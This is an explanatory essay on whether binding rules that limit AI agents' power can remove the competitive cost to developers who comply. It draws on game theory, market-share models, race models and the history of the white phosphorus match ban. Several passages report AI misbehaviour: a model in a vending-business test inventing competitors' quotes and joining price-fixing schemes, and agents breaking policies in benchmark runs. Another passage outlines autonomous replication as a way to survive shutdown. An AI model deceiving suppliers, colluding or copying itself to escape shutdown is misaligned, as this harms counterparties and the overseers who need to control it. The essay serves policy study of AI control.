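# Common Rules Limiting the Power of AI Systems: Can They Remove the Competitive Penalty on Developers Who Comply?

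## Why a developer that restricts its AI alone can lose to rivals

A power restriction limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may acquire or keep, such as money, computing capacity, access rights, copies of itself, influence over people, or the ability to resist shutdown. Developers adopt these restrictions to keep their systems under human control, but the restrictions also tend to make the systems less useful, and customers can buy elsewhere. A developer's competitive penalty is what it loses to rivals because it applies a restriction that they do not. A common rule binds all competing developers at once, so in principle none of them loses business by complying.

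### What power means for an AI system

An AI system's power is its ability to bring about whatever outcomes it is working towards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats resources, information and survival as forms of power. He includes survival because a system that no longer runs cannot achieve anything.

Power helps with almost any task. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. Backup suppliers give the system more options when a delivery fails, and its own computers let it respond faster. Avoiding shutdown also helps, because a shutdown during a busy week would stop it from doing its job. The same steps would help a system that managed traffic or looked for a cancer drug, and none of them requires a desire for power in the human sense. Philosophers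 use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

Researchers dispute how much danger follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that AI agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. For example, money helps people with many goals, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank, because they also care about fairness and about each other. Thorstad finds no good argument for the strongest claim, partly citing the fact that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is thin evidence about an agent with accounts and tools, since a good answer in conversation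 does not guarantee good conduct over weeks of work. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals we cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. It predicts more for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

The competitive penalty depends only on the modest claim that power helps with most tasks. If it does, customers will pay for agents that have power, whether or not any agent ever misuses it. Restricting power improves safety only if some agents would misuse it and their owners would fail to notice in time. A reader persuaded by Thorstad should therefore still expect the penalty, but doubt how much the restriction improves safety.

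### An agent that runs a shop

A hypothetical AI agent manages an online shop, choosing stock, setting prices, answering customers and paying suppliers out of a fixed budget. Its developer limits its power by requiring the owner's approval before it can open accounts, rent computing capacity, copy itself or retain profits. A rival developer sells an agent without these limits, and the restricted agent falls behind in several ways.

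- A wholesaler offers a better price, but only to account holders. The agent has to ask the owner and wait. New marketplaces, payment services and advertising accounts involve the same wait.
- Ten times the usual number of customers write in over a holiday weekend. The rival's agent rents more computing capacity and starts copies of itself to answer them in parallel, while the restricted agent works through a queue.
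- A product sells out in two days. The rival's agent puts the takings straight into new stock. The restricted one can reorder only from what remains of its budget.
- Some things it does not do at all. It misses offers that lapse while the owner is asleep, it builds up no reserve for a bad month, and if its server fails there is no spare copy to take over.

An owner who answers every request within a minute would hardly notice the difference, but people buy such an agent largely to avoid answering requests.

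The same four abilities make an unsupervised agent hard to stop. Grey and Segerie describe autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself without human help, as a combination of earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing copies and adapting to obstacles. A system that could do all of this reliably would survive the shutdown of any one server. The restriction on the shop agent removes the first three abilities, which are also the ones customers pay for.

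Agents of this kind already exist. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI developer and the evaluation company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in an office for about a month. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The store lost money, and Anthropic reported that employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The store became profitable in a second phase, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits to more powerful models and new tools. Because the models and tools improved together, the experiment cannot show how much the extra access from the tools contributed by itself. It does suggest that a lack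 of competence is becoming less of an obstacle for agents, and the less this limits them, the more a restriction on their access will cost.

### Schelling's hockey helmets

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with a *Newsweek* report that professional hockey players still weren't wearing helmets after a hockey stick left Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins with a brain injury. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, but many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, and explained, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He added that if the league forced everyone to wear helmets, they all would and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by Green's injury, announced that he would start wearing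 one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

One anonymous player is weak evidence of what players in general wanted. A Taipei Times (2005) column on Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* claims more broadly that players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favour a compulsory rule when they vote in secret. These choices are consistent because a player who wears a helmet alone gives up an edge to every opponent, whereas a league rule makes all players give up the same edge and protects everyone's head.

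Schelling also noticed that requiring a behavior can change what it signals. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing one that the league requires. A shop agent that keeps asking for permission may seem fussy next to its rivals, but it would seem ordinary if every agent had to ask.

The analogy is imperfect because hockey players risk their own heads, which gives them a strong private reason to want the rule, while much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Developers may therefore be content with a market in which nobody restricts anything, in which case the demand for a common rule would have to come from the public. The rule would still remove the penalty for complying, but there is less reason to expect developers to support it.

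### When a promise is enough and when it is not

Suppose two developers sell shop agents, and each earns 10 when both restrict them. A developer that drops the restriction alone takes 3 in sales from the other. Every unrestricted product also costs each developer 2, because its accidents put shopkeepers off AI agents. The table gives one developer's earnings. The figures are invented, and only their order matters.

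| | Rival restricts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | 10 | 5 |
| Developer does not | 11 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 1 more by dropping the restriction. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and earn 6 each, though they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a choice that is best for it whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both make that choice than if neither does. Promising to keep the restriction does not help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even when certain that the other will keep theirs. An enforced fine of 2 for dropping the restriction does help, because it reduces the 11 to 9 and the 6 to 4, making restriction the better choice in both columns.

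If there is no fine, but insurers charge an extra 2 for an unrestricted agent when it is the only one on the market, the 11 becomes 9 and the other figures stay the same. A developer then prefers to restrict if it expects its rival to restrict (10 against 9), and prefers not to if it expects its rival not to (6 against 5). This is an assurance problem, in which neither developer is tempted to cheat but neither wants to restrict first. Schelling observed that in such cases communication may be all that people need, since nobody has a reason to make the worse choice once everyone expects the better one. If the worse choice is already the custom, the parties need an organised switch, as when a country changes which side of the road it drives on.

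Fear of ridicule and fear of scoring fewer goals both seem to discourage players from wearing helmets. A player who fears only ridicule will wear one as soon as the others do, but a player who thinks a helmet reduces scoring will be tempted to take it off precisely when the others have theirs on.

With more than two parties, the number that join also matters. Schelling looked for the smallest group that gains by holding back even when everyone else carries on, and found that the answer varies with the case. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, even if others use the light for free. Whalers who ration their catch don't benefit, however many they are, if enough other ships hunt without limit. The more whalers hold back, the more a ship outside the scheme can catch. A market for AI agents looks more like whaling wherever customers can switch easily.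 An uncovered rival, one that escapes the rule because of its country, its size, an exemption or evasion, would then gain most when everyone else complies.

### Signs of the problem among AI developers

Besides formal models and experiments on AI races, there is some direct evidence that developers feel this pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since split over the designation. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.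 So a developer that held to its limits did lose a very large customer. But these limits covered what people may do with the AI, not what the AI may acquire, and the government went beyond choosing a better product by punishing its supplier.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same share prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to rivals unless its AI systems help to build their successors. A company in an assurance problem would say that it will slow down if others do, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, since it loses nothing by saying so. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which kind of company they are hearing from.

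Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations in place, the panel no longer put that chance above 10%, which suggests they thought intervention would reduce the risk. These estimates are expert opinion and can't yet be checked against outcomes.

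### The case for binding everyone

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for developers of the most expensive AI models. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he applies Schelling's argument to safety testing. If Company A tests for six months and Company B for three, Company B launches first and takes market share. In the next cycle Company A also tests for three months, then for two, then for one. Neither company wants a dangerous product, but the more careful one loses market share. Bores argues that a legal minimum would stop testing times from shrinking, and he cites cybersecurity as proof that this can work. New York imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017 and on any business handling New Yorkers' data in 2019. The attorney general has won cases against firms that fell short,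 and Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware.

The logic is sound if the market works as Bores describes. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a firm that moved to Delaware and kept its New York customers would still have had to obey the 2019 law. Financial firms may have stayed only because leaving would not have freed them from it. That is encouraging for a rule that covers any firm with customers in the state, but it is little evidence about a rule that covers only firms based there. Testing also differs from a power restriction because it only delays a launch, whereas a restricted shop agent is slower than its rival for as long as it is in use, so the temptation to drop the restriction remains after release.

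Grey and Segerie offer the pharmaceutical industry as a second comparison. Drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market first, but rarely by cutting safety testing. Regulators refuse untested drugs, injured patients can sue, and doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a proven record. Together, these pressures raise the minimum safety standard for the whole industry.

A designer of a common rule for AI can choose among four instruments. A statute requires the restriction, perhaps as a condition of a licence, and a public authority punishes developers who ignore it. Liability rules make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which makes dropping the restriction more expensive. A government purchasing standard excludes products without the restriction from public contracts, so it affects every developer that wants to sell to the government. An agreement among developers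 relies on mutual promises, such as the voluntary commitments on which Anthropic publishes ongoing updates. Unless the parties add penalties or some means of retaliation, such an agreement will probably hold only where each developer is willing to comply as long as the others do.

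## Estimating the penalty and how much a common rule removes

Before choosing among these instruments, a designer needs a rough estimate of the penalty a power restriction imposes on the developer that adopts it, and of how much of that penalty would disappear if rivals had to adopt it too. A common rule can remove the part that arises because customers can buy from unrestricted rivals, but not the part that arises because the product does less.

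### Relative and absolute loss

A restricted developer can lose money in four ways. Its product may be worse, because the agent fails at some tasks or cannot attempt them. Its product may arrive late, because testing or approval takes time while a rival is already selling. Compliance costs money for engineers, auditors and record-keeping. Finally, less money may be reinvested. An agent that cannot keep profits or rent more computers builds up its owner's business more slowly, and a developer with fewer customers has less to spend on its next model.

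Suppose a developer earns 100 if no developer restricts its AI systems, 60 if it alone does, and 90 if they all do. Restricting alone costs it 40. Of this, 30 is relative loss, the difference between what it earns when everyone restricts and what it earns when it restricts alone. This is the competitive penalty, and a rule that covers every rival removes it. The other 10 is absolute loss, which remains even under such a rule because customers get less from a restricted product and so buy less of it.

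Absolute loss can also be negative, as in the earlier example of two developers who both earned more when both restricted their agents.

Most of the four costs contain both kinds of loss. A shop agent that waits for its owner's approval loses sales to agents that do not wait, but the owner would still have to answer its requests if every agent waited. If every developer tests for six months, none gains by launching first, but customers get each new model later. Compliance costs can hurt some developers more than others even when a rule binds them all. A $2 million audit takes 0.2% of revenue from a developer earning $1 billion and 10% from one earning $20 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers for this reason, but those developers would then become rivals that the rule does not cover.

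### Market shares under partial coverage

Economists often model customers' choices with a logit formula, in which developer i's market share is

exp(q_i) / [exp(q_1) + exp(q_2) + … + exp(q_n)]

Here q is the quality of a product as customers see it, and exp(q) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power q. The split of customers between products depends only on differences in q, so a product whose q is 1 higher than a rival's gets about 2.7 times as many customers.

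In this example, three equal developers start with q = 0, and complying with a power restriction lowers a developer's q to −1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, a developer that complies alone gets 0.37 / (0.37 + 1 + 1) of the market, or 15.5%. The same calculation gives the other cases.

| Developers that restrict | Share of each restricted developer | Share of each unrestricted developer |
|---|---|---|
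| None | – | 33.3% |
| One | 15.5% | 42.2% |
| Two | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| All three | 33.3% | – |

A developer that complies alone loses 17.8 percentage points of market share. If the rule also binds a second developer, the first regains 5.7 points, so covering two of the three developers restores only about a third of the loss. The uncovered developer's share rises to 57.6%, higher than when only one developer complied.

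The uncovered rival in this example starts with a third of the market, which is a large gap. With ten equal developers, a lone complier falls from 10% to 3.9%. A rule that binds nine of the ten brings each of them back to 8.5%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The one uncovered developer grows from 10% to 23.2% because the rule binds the others. A designer should therefore consider how much of the market a rule would leave out, without relying on today's shares to judge it.

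Full coverage restores the whole loss in the table only because every customer in the formula must buy from some developer. If customers can also buy nothing, an option with a quality of 0, the three developers each start with 25% of potential customers. A developer that complies alone falls to 10.9%, and if all three comply, each has 17.5%. The common rule then restores 6.6 of the 14.1 percentage points lost by complying alone, less than half. The rest is absolute loss, from customers who go back to doing the work themselves.

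The drop of 1 in quality is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If the restriction lowered q by only 0.1, a lone complier among the original three would keep 31.1% of the market, and there would be little need for a common rule. The formula also divides lost customers among the remaining products in proportion to their market shares. A hospital that stops using one restricted agent would probably prefer another restricted agent, in which case the uncovered rival would gain less than the table shows.

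A restricted developer might try to win customers back by cutting its price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run price elasticities just above one for large language models, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%, so a discount barely raises revenue. The extra use also needs extra computing capacity. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on the model marketplace OpenRouter, also found demand fairly unresponsive to price. In its data, users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or that they trust more. Discounts therefore look like a poor way to offset a restriction that makes a product less useful, though a restriction that customers see as a sign of trustworthiness might not need offsetting.

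### Losses that compound

The share calculation treats the restriction as a fixed drop in quality, but some power restrictions also slow growth. Imagine two AI agents that each run an online business starting with $1,000. One reinvests freely and its business grows by 10% a month, while the other must hand over its profits and its business grows by 5%. After 24 months, the unrestricted business has about $9,850, roughly three times the restricted one's $3,225. By contrast, a business that pays a one-off fee of 10% and then grows as fast as its rival is still only 10% behind after two years.

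Small gaps in coverage can therefore matter more for power restrictions than for one-off costs. If one of these businesses were exempt for only the first six months, it would end that period 32% larger than the other. It would still be 32% larger after the exemption ended, because both would then grow at 5%.

These rates cannot last, because a shop that grows tenfold in two years soon runs short of customers. The gap also shrinks if the owner promptly approves reinvestment instead of taking the profits out. A threefold gap is best read as the result when a restriction halves an agent's growth and nothing else limits that growth.

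Competition can also change which agents remain in use without any developer deciding to weaken its restrictions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes 20 agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. Their standing instructions were slightly different versions of the same original, and the experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. Over repeated rounds, the agents developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. The agents could not respond to one another, so they had no opportunity to scheme. The experiment did not include power restrictions, so it shows only that a simple market can select for traits nobody asked for.

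### A race for a single winner

Measuring the penalty by market share suits a mature industry with many customers, but some people expect a race in which the first developer to build a very powerful AI gains nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard simple model of such a race.

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards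 a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

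Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
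| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, their own included, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has more reason to cut corners.

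A common rule that fixed s at the same level for every team would leave the most capable team in front, so no team would lose its place by complying. But this follows from the model's assumptions that precautions only slow a team down and that a safe AI is as valuable as an unsafe one that happens to succeed. The model therefore contains no absolute loss, and a designer cannot use it to estimate one.

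Under the same assumptions, suppose a rule covers only one of two teams and forces it to be completely safe. If e = 1, μ = 1 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the uncovered team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The covered team wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its rival no longer needs to take such risks to stay ahead. If the rule covered both teams, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. In this kind of race, unlike in the market-share example, a team can therefore benefit from a rule that restrains only that team. This result depends on the uncovered team knowing about the restraint and caring about its own safety.

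### How people behaved in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money for the round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

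Unsafe choices also exposed a winner to the risk of a setback that wiped out everything earned in the task. This risk rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 27 units each if the maximum risk was 60%, but about 61 if it was 10%. A rule requiring Safe play would therefore have raised both players' earnings when the maximum risk was 60% and slightly lowered them when it was 10%.

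The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the findings below are exploratory and would need to be confirmed by further experiments.

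The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). In the model the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

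Falling behind had a weaker effect. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (0.296 in log-odds). This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

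If developers copy each other as these participants seem to have done, even one rival outside the rule takes customers from covered developers and also gives them a reason to evade the rule or lobby against it. However, participants always had one opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. It also did not test a common rule, since no group played under one. Finally, the players put only themselves at risk, whereas a developer's risky choices can harm outsiders.

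### Customers who want safety and prizes that reward speed

Two economic models from late 2026 reach quite different conclusions about competition, mainly because they place the harm on different people.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency using it loses reputation or faces penalties. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how much accidents cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that accident cost. Each firm buys safety training until another unit of data costs more than the accidents it would prevent.

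Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from the others. The provider also has a reason to invest, since it can charge more for a safer model. But it bargains with each firm separately and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little, even though the firms would jointly be willing to pay for more safety.

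A minimum standard below what the market already delivers changes nothing in this model. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profit, because the provider then supplies safety that the firms wanted but could not arrange to buy. This is another case of negative absolute loss. A very strict standard cuts profits and may lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so fines and the chance of detection do not affect these results. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI less useful. The last assumption is reasonable for training a chatbot not to give false legal advice, but much less reasonable for a rule that denies an agent accounts, copies or money.

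*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) instead models three AI labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Their chances of winning it follow the logit formula from the market-share example, with arrival dates in place of quality. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

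The model calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If a common rule moves all three labs together, delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points a month, which makes up for receiving profits later. A lab that races requires about 8.3 points. It requires an extra 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and about 7.5 more because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. In the baseline case, racing labs put 50% of their computing capacity into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

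If one lab alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The "about a third" in the market-share example is a different measure, the share of lost business that a partial rule returns to the developers that comply.

These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. With a 25% chance instead, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share, so the model is not evidence that real contests are that strong. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so it does not include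 the absolute loss from waiting 69 months for better AI.

The penalty for complying with a power restriction depends largely on who would suffer if the agent misused its power. Shop owners would suffer directly if an agent overspent, so many would choose a spending cap even without a law, as Tsoy's travel agencies choose safety. They have less reason to pay for a limit on self-copying if the main danger is to strangers. A rule's designer can therefore expect different penalties for different clauses, and can make mandatory only the limits that customers would not buy voluntarily.

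### Measurements from real and simulated products

Early measurements of how restrictions affect an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) found that narrower tool permissions cut task success from 84.51% to 60.06%, while catastrophic failures fell from 4.48% to 0.60%. By contrast, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found no loss of usefulness from fixed software rules that block forbidden actions by specialised agents. Without the rules, agents broke the relevant policies in 20% to 78% of runs. With them, average usefulness rose on all three sets of tasks, although several increases were too small to distinguish from chance. A likely explanation is that a specialised agent rarely needs the actions its rules forbid, whereas narrower permissions can remove tools the task requires.

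The penalty also depends on how developers restrict their systems. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training agents to refuse unsafe requests makes them worse at long tasks even when no threat is present, and still leaves them open to exploitation. They recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and enforcing those limits outside the model. If they are right, some of the usefulness developers now lose is due to a poor method of restriction, and a rule that prescribed refusal training would impose that loss on every developer.

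Simulated businesses match the shop agent more closely. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and the result is averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than some earlier models, showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking conduct, and performed worse. The later Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to use in negotiations with suppliers, and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

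The test does not show that good behaviour caused Opus 4.8's weaker result, because the models differ in many other respects. Opus 4.8 resisted adversarial agents poorly, which alone could have lowered its earnings. Inventing a quote is also a form of dishonesty, which a limit on accounts or copies would not prevent. Measuring the penalty properly would require running the same model with and without the restriction.

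Evidence on how quickly customers move is better, though none of it concerns restrictions. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gain most of their users within weeks, and that some releases mainly take users from rivals while others mainly bring in new ones. A developer could therefore lose much of a model's initial uptake through a short delay, but it would lose ground to a rival only if the rival's release took users it would otherwise have had. Demirer and colleagues, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, found frequent turnover among the leading models. But they also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, so existing customers may be slower to leave than this turnover suggests. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so its users probably switch more readily than companies that have built their software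 around one supplier.

None of these studies offers real customers the same agent at the same price, with and without a power restriction, and records how many leave. Such a trial would directly measure the loss to a developer that complies alone. A second trial, in which every available agent had the restriction, would show how much of that loss remained under a common rule. Both would have to run for many months to detect slower growth. Until someone runs them, anyone designing a common rule has to rely on evidence from older industries, where economists have measured what environmental and other common rules cost the firms that had to follow them.

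## What earlier common rules did for the firms they bound

Match makers, potters and fireworks firms all told their governments that they would give up a harmful practice if their rivals had to do the same. Some got the law they asked for, so there is a record of how the law affected the harm and their business.

### White phosphorus matches

For most of the nineteenth century, matches that would strike on any rough surface had white phosphorus in their heads. Doctors believed that particles of it entered match workers' jaws through decayed teeth. The bone then died, and surgeons sometimes had to remove the entire jaw. Workers called the disease, phosphorus necrosis, "phossy jaw". John B. Andrews, who led an American campaign for labour laws, studied it for the US government in 1909, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910) published the results. Agents who visited 15 of the country's 16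 match factories found 16 cases. Andrews then visited workers at home around three of the factories and found 82.

A harmless substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, already existed. The French state had a monopoly on matches and had to compensate its sick workers, which reduced its profits. It therefore paid experts to find a safer ingredient and banned white phosphorus in 1897. Because it had no rivals, it faced no competitive penalty and only had to weigh the extra cost of the new match against the cost of the disease.

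One American company had put thousands of boxes of safe matches on sale a few years before Andrews's study. The matches worked well, but the public did not know about the danger of ordinary ones and would not pay more, so the company withdrew them. Its president put the extra cost of making them at less than 5%, but competition was so keen that this was enough to stop any firm from switching alone. Two other large manufacturers, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, said they would gladly obey a uniform law.

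European governments had first tried to make white phosphorus safer to work with by requiring ventilation, dental inspections, separate lunch rooms and mouthwash. Some also limited the amount of phosphorus in the paste. Phosphorus necrosis became rarer but did not disappear. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) reports that Sweden, which had some of the strictest rules, had 24.5 cases per thousand workers in its phosphorus-match factories in 1901–1905 and about 10 per thousand in 1911–1915. Denmark banned white phosphorus in matches in 1874, and Andrews found no record of a case there in the following 35 years.

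The precautions were also expensive, and they helped drive small manufacturers out of business. Belgian firms found them so irksome that in 1895 they said they would welcome a ban once other countries adopted one. A common ban would have cost these firms less than a lenient rule that required constant precautions.

In 1906 seven countries, including Germany, France and Italy, signed a convention at Bern that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Sweden stayed out. It banned the sale of these matches at home but let its factories make them for export, including to the United States, until 1920. By the end of 1925, Britain, Japan, China, India and a dozen others had joined the convention.

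### Why a tax and a freed patent did the work of a ban

The United States did not sign. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, describes how nearly everyone concerned wanted abolition but the federal system obstructed it. No state would act first because each feared that its match factories would move to another state, and the federal government had no power to regulate business within a state. The states therefore faced the same problem as the manufacturers.

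Congress did have the power to tax, and in 1904 the Supreme Court had upheld a very heavy federal tax on margarine coloured to look like butter. The campaigners proposed to treat matches the same way. U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set a tax of two cents per hundred matches. That came to 10 to 20 cents on a box of 500 to 1,000 matches, which then cost about five cents. White phosphorus saved the manufacturer at most about a quarter of a cent a box. The tax was therefore at least forty times the saving, and no firm that had to pay it could gain by using white phosphorus.

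The rest of the Act kept firms from avoiding the tax. Manufacturers had to register, post a bond of at least $1,000, and put a tax stamp and a factory number on every package. A manufacturer who cheated could lose the factory. The Act also banned imports of white phosphorus matches starting in January 1913 and required foreign governments to certify, after inspection, that matches shipped to the United States contained no white phosphorus. An export ban followed in January 1914, closing the loophole Sweden had left. The tax on matches sold by domestic firms took effect in January 1915.

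The Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on the substitute for white phosphorus. If Congress had taxed white phosphorus and left the patent alone, every other manufacturer would have needed Diamond's permission to stay in business. Diamond offered its rivals licences, and Congress argued mostly over the terms. According to Moss, a committee asked a representative of the independent firms whether they had accepted because the deal was good business or because they felt compelled. He answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond softened its terms, then handed the patent to trustees, and in January 1911, at President Taft's request, gave it up.

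Without the tax, freeing the patent would still have left the safe match slightly more expensive than the poisonous one, and competition would have kept it off the market as before. Together, the two measures gave all manufacturers a cheap alternative and an equal reason to use it.

Diamond's motives were mixed. One of the campaign's leaders recalled that the company began to cooperate only after Andrews's organisation documented cases among Diamond's workers that the company had previously denied. The company's dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his job.

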